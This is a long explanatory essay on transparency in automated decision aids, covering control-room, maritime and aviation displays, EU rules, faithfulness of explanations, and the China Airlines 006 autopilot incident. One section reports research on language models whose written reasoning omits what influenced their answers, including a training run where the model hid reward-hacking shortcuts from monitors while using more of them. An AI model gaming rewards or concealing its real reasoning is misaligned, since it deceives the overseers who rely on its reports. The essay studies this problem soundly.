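In one of their examples, an operator supervises several unmanned vehicles. The planning program sends a vehicle that is not the closest to the target, which looks like an error. In the proposed display, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive and more solid the better its equipment suits the task. The operator sees a large, faint icon next to a smaller, solid one and can tell at a glance that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment. The display conveys this level 2 information without showing a search tree or cost values.

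Another example is a robot that travels with an infantry squad. If its plan is to cross open ground but it has no data on where it could shelter from enemy fire, it should report the gap to the soldiers. Operators of any aid need to know when a crucial fact is missing, since a plan made without it can look the same as a plan made with it.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three of theirs. Someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. The model is therefore compatible with much of the case for hiding the computation. A pilot who hears "Climb, Climb" gets part of level 1 and almost nothing else.

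Supporters of transparency want operators to accept the aid's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. This is a stricter test than asking whether operators like the display. They don't expect transparency to increase trust, since an operator who learns from the display that an aid is unreliable in fog should trust it less in fog.

Level 3 is the hardest to design because people misread probabilities. For example, a rise from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges or graphics instead of single numbers. In one air traffic study they cite, colours and symbols that marked the limits of the uncertainty worked better than a probability, with or without the logic behind it.

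They also advise military designers to express forecasts as the chance of success, because people who think in terms of losses tend to gamble to avoid them. The advice seems doubtful for collision avoidance. "A 98 percent chance of passing clear" and "a one in fifty chance of passing too close" describe the same forecast, and a designer who always chooses the first wording nudges the operator to accept the plan.

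The model's main weakness is that its levels are loosely defined. Chen and colleagues list an agent's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Skraaning and colleagues found that displays based on the model put the same kind of information at different levels, and that even designs from the laboratory that created the model were inconsistent. Two experiments that compare level 2 with level 3 may therefore be comparing different things.

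Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) reviewed their own projects in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* and concluded that the model remained effective for building shared understanding and well-judged trust. Skraaning and colleagues disagreed two years later, finding the experimental results on awareness, workload and performance too inconsistent to validate it. The model is still useful as a checklist, because it helps a designer notice when a display leaves out what the machine expects to happen, whichever level that item belongs to.

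### What a ship's aid would show

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed radar displays for people who supervise self-steering ships. In their main illustration, another ship is approaching head-on and the system intends to turn 12 degrees to starboard. They sorted the information by the stages of the system's processing, from sensor input to decision, and not by Chen's levels, but most of it fits those levels. The forecast in the bottom row of this table goes beyond their displays.

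| Level | On the ship's display |
|---|---|
| 1: goals, status and action | "GW" for give way; the planned track for the next 18 minutes; present and next course and speed; whether each sensor is working |
| 2: reasons | The ship on a collision course in red, labelled as head-on; a second ship in orange that matters during the turn; an outline of where the ship can manoeuvre in the next six minutes; the factors behind the chosen safe speed |
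| 3: outcome and uncertainty | The predicted closest distance after the turn, with its likely range; what the system assumes the other ship will do |

The forecast takes little calculation. Suppose the ships are eight nautical miles apart on exactly opposite courses, each making 15 knots, and the supervised ship turns at once. Because the speeds are equal, the closest distance is

d = R sin(θ/2)

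where R is the present distance and θ is the angle of the turn. A turn of 12 degrees gives 0.84 miles, sixteen minutes later. If the system has the other ship's course wrong by up to two degrees, the true distance could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.0 miles.

All of these figures assume that the other ship keeps its course. The regulations require both ships to turn to starboard when they meet head-on, and if the other ship also turned 12 degrees that way, the distance would double to about 1.7 miles. If its crew turned 12 degrees to port by mistake, the ships would collide. The assumption matters far more than the two-degree error, so a level 3 display that gave only "0.84 miles, plus or minus 0.15" would leave out what the operator most needs to watch, which is whether the other ship changes course.

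van de Merwe and colleagues add information in the reverse of the order in which the system processes it. They reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, so the minimum display shows the decision. A fuller version adds the analysis behind it, and the fullest adds the input data. Showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor.

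This order seems right for the machine's reasons but not for sensor status, which appears only in the fullest version. An operator who doesn't know that a radar has failed can't judge a decision based on it, so every version should show sensor failures.

Two working navigators checked the displays by explaining how they thought the system would resolve each of five traffic situations. This kind of check can show whether the symbols are readable, but not whether they help. Van de Merwe's later thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tested the approach on 34 navigators and found effects on awareness and task performance. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that participants preferred the layers that helped them look ahead, but also found a tendency towards passive decision-making.

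### Translucent machines

The ship's designers can choose which of its planner's reasons to show, but a deep neural network may contain no reasons that they could display. For such cases, Skraaning and colleagues propose a "translucent" box, which gives the operator a useful but limited view of the machine's workings. It is a middle option between a glass box, whose workings are visible, and a black box, whose workings are hidden.

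They match each kind of box to a depth of operator comprehension. With full comprehension, operators deeply understand how the automation works. With attainable comprehension, they can put together a simplified rationale for what an otherwise opaque machine does. With minimal comprehension, the automation works unseen.

In the case of the nuclear plant leak, an operator with full comprehension would understand how the aid simulates the cooling circuit and scores each run. At the attainable depth, the operator would know that the aid looks for the leak that best explains all the readings together, that a leak in the sampling line fitted best this afternoon, and that a leak in a pump seal fitted almost as well. At the minimal depth, the operator would see only a recommendation to close the valve, or the valve would close automatically.

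Attainable comprehension looks like the right target for this aid. Skraaning and colleagues also note that operators need to be able to understand and predict the automation, while licence holders and regulators need to be able to trace why it failed, to prevent the failure from happening again. The aid can store all four hundred runs for the investigators and still give the operator three sentences.

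But Skraaning and colleagues found no existing method for designing a translucent machine. They suggest relationships such as rider and horse, or hunter and dog, as possible starting points. A rider knows what tends to frighten the horse without knowing anything about its brain. They also ask what risks come with informing operators only on a need-to-know basis. Their own definition carries one such risk, because it says that the simplified rationale should justify the machine's decisions and build trust in them, and a false rationale can do both.

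### What European rules require

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Operational explainability means giving these users understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produced a result, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

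EASA requires the company seeking approval to decide, for each output, how much explanation its users need. The company should consider the task, the situation, the users' expertise and how much they generally trust the system. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and the company should time explanations to suit the urgency of the situation. The company also has to make sure the explanations are valid.

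On this approach, a collision alert could be one word, with the reasons available after landing, while a tool that replans a route two hours ahead would have to show the pilot much more. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgement, how much users need to know, to the company, which has an obvious interest in deciding that they need little.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but it applies unevenly to the systems discussed here. Article 13 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, but must cover its ability to explain its output only where applicable.

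Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

Neither article requires a supplier to show the machine's reasons on the operator's screen. A power plant could probably meet much of Article 14 with an ecological display, a stop button and good training. But the law does require operators to know the system's limits, and a display of the process can't supply that part of shared situation awareness.

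The two articles apply directly to AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so they could cover a decision aid in a power plant. Aircraft and marine equipment have their own safety laws, and lawmakers mainly have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for those sectors.

Under the Act as adopted, Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 August 2026 to AI for uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Which dates apply to suppliers depends on whether that postponement is in force.

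### When the stated reason is not the real one

Showing an operator the machine's reasons helps as intended only if those reasons actually produced the recommendation. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. An explanation can be plausible, and even correct about the plant, without being faithful.

Designers run this risk whenever they use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces reasons for an opaque model's output afterwards. Skraaning and colleagues list some common techniques: fitting a simpler model to the opaque one, estimating how much each input influenced the output, and drawing pictures of the model.

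LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), combines the first two. Suppose a neural network gives a 92 percent probability of a leak. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the plant's readings, runs each through the network and records the answers. It then looks for a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum of a few readings, that gives nearly the same answers as the network f in the neighbourhood of the real case. In outline, it minimises

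Σₖ wₖ [f(zₖ) − g(zₖ)]²

where zₖ is the kth altered set of readings and the weight wₖ is larger for sets close to the real one. If the falling level has the largest coefficient in g, the screen reports the falling level as the main reason.

This kind of explanation is useful because it describes how the network responds to small changes. But many of the altered sets of inputs describe plants that can't exist, such as one in which the water warms up without expanding. The network's answers for those cases affect the explanation, even though the operator will never see them. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a discriminatory model that could detect the artificial cases and gave unbiased answers for them, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

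An explanation can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose most of the leaks in the network's training records began during the day shift, and the network learned to raise its estimate in the afternoon. If it detected a leak one afternoon, an explanation that cited only the falling level and the balanced flows would sound right, because those facts do point to a leak. But it would not warn the operator that the aid might miss the same leak at night.

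Faithfulness matters less in this example because the plant's readings show that water is escaping, however the aid reached that conclusion. An operator who can check the stated facts and follow the inference has a good reason to look for a leak. Faithfulness matters when the operator can't make that check or has to predict when the aid will be wrong. Showing the machine's reasons is supposed to help most in these cases, since a display of the process can already support the check when the operator is able to make it.

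Engineers can test whether an aid's explanations are faithful before it goes into service. They can change the factor an explanation cites, then one it leaves out, such as the time of day, and see whether the diagnosis changes in each case. Adebayo and colleagues ran a cruder test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random ones and found that some popular explanation methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of each picture, so those highlights could not have been explaining the networks' decisions.

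### Assistants that write out their reasoning

Large language models seem to offer an easier route, because they can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences and answer questions about it. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word a model produces depends on the words before it, so the written steps can help it reach the answer and are not merely a post hoc explanation. But factors that don't appear in the text can also influence the answer.

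Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 percent.

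Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on one of its newest models. Google's fuller account, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), includes an analysis of reward hacking in a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. Cheng quotes this analysis in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). In reward hacking, a model gets a good score by a shortcut its designers didn't intend. In this run, a penalty for such shortcuts had also reached the model's written reasoning.

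Over the course of training, the share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. If the features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

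In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. However, the runs were small, and the shortcuts came from training, not from advising an operator. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This is another reason not to treat such text as a record of how a model reached its answer.

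The result should worry suppliers of control-room assistants. They will want explanations that operators find clear and reassuring, and may train the assistant on operators' ratings. If operators give lower ratings to explanations that admit to a guess or a weak source, the assistant may learn to leave out the admission while still relying on the guess or source.

Published trials of these assistants with working operators are still rare and have not answered the main questions. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) described a September 2026 pilot of an assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance images. The assistant runs offline. When an analyst asks a question, it searches the air force's manuals for the 20 most similar passages, ranks them again with a slower, more accurate model, and passes at most five to a language model, which writes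 an answer with references to its sources.

Four analysts took a ten-question test on the manual, which they could consult. They needed 26.5 minutes on average, while the assistant matched their score of eight out of ten in 7.1 minutes. No analyst worked with the assistant, so the pilot can't show whether an analyst would have caught its two wrong answers or been misled by a confident justification for them. Dantas and colleagues plan to compare work with and without the assistant in a later study.

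Their design partly avoids the problem of unfaithful reasoning because each answer cites the passages it draws on. An analyst can open the manual and check whether it supports the claim, without knowing how the model reached it. A control-room assistant could similarly link each statement about the plant to the gauge it came from. The operator could then catch a misquoted reading or a rule that isn't in the manual, but the citations and links wouldn't reveal a relevant passage or reading that the assistant had left out.

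The assistant also adapts to its users by using highly rated answers as examples for later ones, and it can turn a comment attached to a poor rating into a standing instruction. In one test, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and the assistant soon began to use them. A request about layout is harmless, but a comment such as "don't mention unlikely alternatives" could remove the pump seal from every later diagnosis. An operator starting the next shift would need to see which instructions were active, and Chen's model places that information at level 1.

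## The case for aids that inform instead of recommending

An aid that explains its recommendation still leaves the operator with one answer to accept or reject. David Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) that this divides the work badly even when the answer is usually right. Woods worked at the research centre of Westinghouse, which built nuclear reactors, and wrote as companies began to sell expert systems as consultants. He wanted computers to help people work through a decision, much as Sheridan's research staff would, instead of giving them a solution.

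### The person as gatherer and filter

Woods described a hypothetical computer consultant and left readers to judge how closely real products resembled it. The user starts a session, and the program prompts for the data it needs and offers a solution. The user may be able to request a justification before acting on the solution or overriding it. The user's job is therefore to supply data and filter out bad answers. Some designers suggested letting doctors enter facts that they considered important but that the program would not use, in the hope that doctors would then accept its diagnosis.

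Filtering is awkward because these programs often list several possibilities with a confidence score for each. The user has to decide whether to act on the most likely one or on a less likely one that would be more dangerous to miss. The scores can also be misleading because many programs used them only to rank the possibilities. A possibility scored 0.8 was not necessarily twice as likely as one scored 0.4, although it looked that way on the screen.

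Woods quotes a complaint that programs for laying out integrated circuits do the whole job except for five wires, which they leave for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so they have to think the problem through from the beginning.

### Responsibility without authority

People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both the responsibility and the authority to decide. A user of the computer consultant stays responsible for the outcome but has authority over the machine only in principle. Woods called this a double bind. Suppose the operator of the nuclear plant ignores the advice to close the sampling valve, and the leak gets worse. The operator will have to explain why they overruled a system that is nearly always right. An operator who fears this enough will follow every recommendation. The alternative is to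 find a reason to call the machine unreliable and reject all its advice.

Woods cites reports of this bind with earlier decision aids and in an automated steel mill, but gives no figures for how often it occurs. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) heard similar worries from doctors and other clinicians who treat injured children. Some feared that ignoring an AI recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble, and one surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the system in a real emergency. The clinicians made these comments after an online experiment, so the comments show that clinicians anticipate the bind, but not that it changes what they do.

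Filtering also takes skill, which people keep by practising. A user who only accepts or rejects solutions gets less practice at finding them, a problem engineers already knew from automated process control. Woods thought commercial pressures were making the problem worse. Some developers worried that competitors could copy a program from its explanations. Others saw little point in explanations that taught employees enough to leave and compete with the company.

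### The joint cognitive system

Woods's alternative was to design the person and the machine as one unit, which he and Erik Hollnagel had named a joint cognitive system. They defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and adjust its actions. The test of a joint system is how well the person and the machine perform together, and Woods wanted them to do better together than either could alone. By this test, a more accurate program can be a worse aid if people work badly with it.

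An operator could guard against bad advice by solving every problem independently and comparing answers. Woods pointed out that the person then duplicates the machine, whereas a partner with different knowledge might make the pair more reliable. Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, cite some evidence for this from an earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk, in which a person and an expert system each had only part of the data and had to cooperate. When people had an accurate idea of how the system worked, the pairs did better if person and system used different procedures. The participants were not experts and the task was simple, but the result is evidence against making a machine reason exactly as its operator does.

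Woods also drew on studies of people asking for help with a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and gave an answer, which often solved a narrower problem than the one the person had. In the better meetings, the adviser and the person worked out together what the problem was.

### Filtering as signal detection

The same mathematics that scores a freeze-probe test can describe how well an operator filters advice. Here a hit is overriding a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is overriding a right one. Sensitivity is the operator's ability to tell wrong advice from right. The criterion is how much evidence the operator needs before overriding. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, the usual measures are

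d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means that the operator overrides less readily.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Whenever the operator overrides it, the operator's own choice works out 70 percent of the time. Overriding a right answer then loses 0.3 of a correct outcome on average, and overriding a wrong one gains 0.7. The expected number of correct outcomes is

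900 − 270F + 70H

| Errors caught (H) | Good advice overridden (F) | d′ | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 900 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 908 |
| 67% | 20% | 1.3 | 893 |
| 36% | 5% | 1.3 | 912 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.8 | 881 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 943 |

An operator who catches half the errors and overrides a tenth of the good advice adds eight correct outcomes. A more suspicious operator with the same sensitivity catches two thirds of the errors but does worse than the machine alone, because there are nine times as many right answers to wrongly override. Adjusting the criterion can get this operator to about 912 correct outcomes at most. Reaching 943 requires better discrimination, which can only come from information or skill.

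The operator can improve on this machine only if they are nearly four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the aid were right in 990 cases, the ratio would have to exceed 42. A more accurate aid therefore makes filtering its answers harder and gives the operator fewer errors to learn from.

The figure of 70 percent is based on the assumption that a case can have several acceptable answers, as when an aircraft has more than one safe heading. On a yes-or-no question, overriding right advice always gives a wrong answer. The operator who catches half the errors and overrides a tenth of the good advice would bring the total down to 860, and the most discerning operator would reach 935. Woods admitted that very little was known in 1985 about how well people filter a machine's solutions, or what helps them do it.

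### Machine output as evidence

Woods proposed that operators treat a machine's output as testimony to weigh with everything else they know. The value of that testimony depends on the machine's criterion as well as its sensitivity.

Suppose an aid gives a leak warning in 90 percent of real leaks and 5 percent of harmless drops in level. A warning is then 18 times as likely when there is a leak. If the operator had put the chance of a leak at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the warning raises the odds to 18 to 9, a chance of 67 percent. If a cautious designer then adjusts the aid to warn more readily, it might catch 98 percent of leaks but also react to 20 percent of harmless drops. Its sensitivity, measured by d′, is about the same, but a warning is now 4.9 times as likely when there is a leak, and raises the chance to 35 percent. A designer who wants to miss nothing can therefore make each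 warning much less informative, so the operator needs to know how readily the aid warns.

### Critics and comparison displays

One such aid is the critiquing system, in which the operator proposes a plan and the program comments on it. An early example, Perry Miller's ATTENDING, criticised a doctor's plan for anaesthetising a patient. According to Woods, useful comments include warnings that a plan lacks something it needs, reminders of relevant facts and reports of side effects.

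An operator can use an aid's information about the plant without having to accept its plan. In the control room, the operator might enter a plan to leave the sampling valve open until the chemists draw their sample at four. The aid could report that this will lower the level by about two points, which still leaves fourteen hours before the heaters switch off. It might also report that if the leak is in the pump seal, closing the valve later won't stop it.

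A critiquing program can check a plan for a few known dangers without being able to solve the whole problem. But an operator may take the absence of comments as approval when the program never checked for the danger in question. The program also needs a plan to criticise, so it can't help an operator who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

Another approach is to display the operator's choice beside the machine's. Tolcott and colleagues, at the company Decision Science Consortium, recommended this after watching eight US Air Force specialists use a mock-up of a planning tool. The tool ranked airbases as targets by dividing the estimated benefit of attacking each by its cost, and the specialists had to explain the ranking. They typically worked out their own ranking first, compared it with the tool's and asked about the differences. Some disagreed with the tool's measure of benefit, and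 others apparently overlooked that it was planning two or three days ahead.

The specialists had reason to question the tool. While scoring the answers, the researchers noticed that it always gave a high value to attacking unsheltered aircraft at bases with only one or two of them, which contradicted "any reasonable answer". A screen that broke down the score for two options side by side could have exposed this quickly. However, the study only weakly supports the design, because it had eight participants with about two hours each, the researchers called the results only suggestive, and nobody tested the side-by-side display.

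### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, revived Woods's argument and applied it to modern machine learning. He compares two friends: Bluster, who always gives an opinion and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives the evidence for and against it. Miller calls aids that work like Prudence evaluative AI. He sketches one for skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, and that its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it.

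Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version with a measure called weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence e and a hypothesis h, it is

w = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Adding w to the log odds before the evidence gives the log odds after it. Suppose the nuclear plant's operator thinks a leaking pump seal and a leaking sampling line are equally likely. The drain that collects water from the seal shows no flow, which happens in 10 percent of seal leaks and 90 percent of sampling-line leaks. The weight for a seal leak is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2 with natural logarithms, so the probability of a seal leak falls from 50 to 10 percent.

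Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a program's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. When the program was wrong, the prediction group gave the same wrong answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the evidence group. When the program was right, the evidence group gave a different answer 24 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the prediction group. The two groups took about the same time, and the evidence group was slightly more accurate overall.

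However, the program was wrong about half of the twelve houses, which greatly favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. If people behaved the same way with a program that was right nine times in ten, those given predictions would be right in at least 74 percent of cases and those given evidence in at most 73 percent. This is not a forecast, because people might well rely more on a better program. But the experiment doesn't show that withholding the recommendation would help when the aid is good.

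Evidence is also hard to separate from recommendation. Anyone who adds up the weights can work out which answer the program would recommend. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and every participant chose medium. Dropping four conditions from Miller's skin display is already a judgement, and a doctor may not think to reconsider them.

Miller argues that giving people evidence for several hypotheses keeps them from fixating on one. But he cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who kept an open mind did little better than those who fixated. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a recommendation may do little harm if the operator then tests it.

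### Informing pilots before the emergency

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 32 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots had to choose where to land after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack or the closure of their destination. They were split into four groups of eight. The first group had a plain table of nearby airports. The second saw up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. The third saw coloured hints throughout the flight about possible problems at each airport, and the fourth had both the hints and the recommendations.

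When Hamburg closed, the system recommended Hanover, but its data didn't include traffic, and other aircraft were already filling Hanover up. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic. So did four pilots with hints, three with both recommendations and hints, and one with the plain table. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the plain-table group. The groups were so small that the difference between recommendations and hints could easily be due to chance.

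The pilots with the least help from AI were the least likely to overlook the traffic. The hints marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Highlighting a fact can therefore steer a decision much as a recommendation does. But after the engine failure, pilots using the hints decided 99 seconds sooner than those with the plain table.

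### What informing costs

Critics of this approach object that information takes time to use, but experimental results differ on how much. Zhang and colleagues found that recommendations were no faster than hints, because pilots had to check the recommendations. In a word-puzzle experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured 48.5 seconds per decision when people explored evidence and 28.9 seconds when they received a recommendation, with no significant difference in accuracy.

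Benk and Miller still prefer letting people explore the evidence, because recommendations lowered people's criterion for deciding that the words shared a theme. The lower criterion may have corrected a bias, since people without any aid were very cautious and would have missed many real themes. It is more worrying where a false positive does serious harm, as in the forensic work that inspired the experiment.

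A more serious objection is that informing wastes the machine's advantage when the machine is better than the person. In the earlier example, an operator who is right 70 percent of the time alone would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time with the information to do better than by obeying the aid. LeMay and Wild (1988), in *Why some decision aids work and others do not*, report an aid that did not help expert operators. One reason they considered was that it generated so many possibilities that operators ignored most of them.

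Mastrianni and colleagues compared informing with recommending in a study of 35 clinicians, who decided under time pressure whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A summary of the patient's condition did not significantly improve their decisions. When a recommendation was added, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no aid, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. These results support recommending less firmly than they seem to, because the difference between the summary with a recommendation and the summary alone was not significant. Clinicians in the recommendation condition were also more accurate before they saw the recommendation, when they had only the same kind of summary. They were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in the summary-only condition.

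A recommendation's value also depends on what happens when it is wrong. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a simulator study of aircraft icing, found that wrong commands were more harmful than wrong reports of the aircraft's state. Miller accepts that evaluative aids demand more mental effort. He proposes them for infrequent, important decisions when there is time to explore, and thinks recommendations may still be better for decisions made in large numbers.

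An aid can also inform first and recommend later. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots who followed the hints before receiving a recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner than those who received only the recommendation, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.07). Those who followed the hints had often already picked an airport, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. The clinicians also received their recommendations late, after the case had been read out, and some used them to check a decision they had already made. But in 134 of 408 decisions, the clinicians answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

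## What happens when hidden automation fails

Hiding a machine's workings from its operator is easiest to defend when the operator will never have to do the machine's job. But operators in power plants and airliners are on duty partly because the machine may fail. If it does, they must understand both the process and what the machine has been doing to it.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that the engineers then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. In a process plant, this usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

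An experienced operator changes a plant's output by hand in a few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new value. A novice overshoots and has to correct, so the output swings around the target. These skills fade without practice. After years of watching an automatic controller, an expert who has to take over may handle the plant like a novice, just when the plant is already malfunctioning and needs better handling than usual.

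The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, a condition researchers call being out of the loop. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to work out what was likely to happen and what they might have to do about it, which they couldn't learn from a glance at the gauges. When an alarm calls an operator to a plant that is failing quickly, the operator has no time to build that picture before acting.

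Operators can't be relied on to catch failures by watching, because even highly motivated people can monitor a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check the computer's decisions one by one, because it makes them faster and from more data than a person could. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is a weak check if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

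Bainbridge based this argument on scattered studies and knowledge of particular plants, so it explains how automation can disable an operator but not how often this happens.

Few of the remedies in Bainbridge's paper involve showing the operator more. If stopping the process is cheap and simple, the machine should stop it automatically. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators need practice, either on a simulator or by controlling the real process for a short time each shift. Operators at one plant switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present, apparently to get this practice. The paper's most useful rule for displays is that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

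### Compensation up to a limit

An automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose that the reactor's pressuriser has a controller that holds the level steady by pumping in extra water. If a leak removes water at a rate L, and the pump can add at most U, the mass of water in the tank changes at the rate

dM/dt = min(L, U) − L

The tank's net loss is zero as long as the leak, L, is no larger than the pump's spare capacity, U. Suppose the leak starts at zero and grows by one kilogram per second every hour, and the pump has six kilograms per second to spare. The level stays flat for six hours. An hour later the tank is losing one kilogram per second, and the loss is still growing. An operator who watched only the level would have had no warning before the pump reached its limit, while one who watched the pump's output would have seen it climbing from the start.

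An autopilot concealed a failed engine in this way on 19 February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight from its data recorder. China Airlines flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles, with 274 people on board, when its outer right-hand engine stopped responding to the throttle and then flamed out. The thrust of the other three engines turned the aircraft's nose to the right and tended to roll it the same way. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the panels on the wings that control roll.

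| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute the bank changed by only a degree or so, while the autopilot used all the control it had. Sixty-seven seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft was banked 64 degrees the other way. At about that point the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, which removed the remaining correction to the left. The captain had not used the rudder. The aircraft rolled over, lost 10,000 feet in 33 seconds and shed parts of its tail before the crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

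The autopilot's corrections were visible in the control wheel in front of the captain, which had turned 23 degrees, but the captain was attending to the engine and the falling airspeed. A warning when the autopilot reached its limit would have given the crew about a minute, without explaining how the autopilot calculated its corrections. Bainbridge had made a similar proposal two years earlier, that automatic controls also monitor for unusual movements in the quantities they deal with.

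Such a warning would have worked only if the captain had then responded correctly. Boeing's training manual told pilots to apply rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and to hold the controls firmly when disengaging the autopilot. The captain had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during initial training but had never had one in the air. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot was a contributing factor. It also cited research showing that a pilot who has been monitoring needs time to assess the situation before taking control.

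Giving the autopilot more authority would have solved only part of the problem. With control of the rudder, it could have kept the wings level for longer. But the aircraft was 4,000 feet above the normal cruising altitude for three engines, so it would have kept losing speed until someone started a descent.

After the aircraft had rolled, better displays probably would not have helped. The attitude indicators, which show pitch and bank, apparently worked throughout, but the crew saw them turn over and concluded that they had failed. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and the horizon was visible.

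### A hidden correction on a false reading

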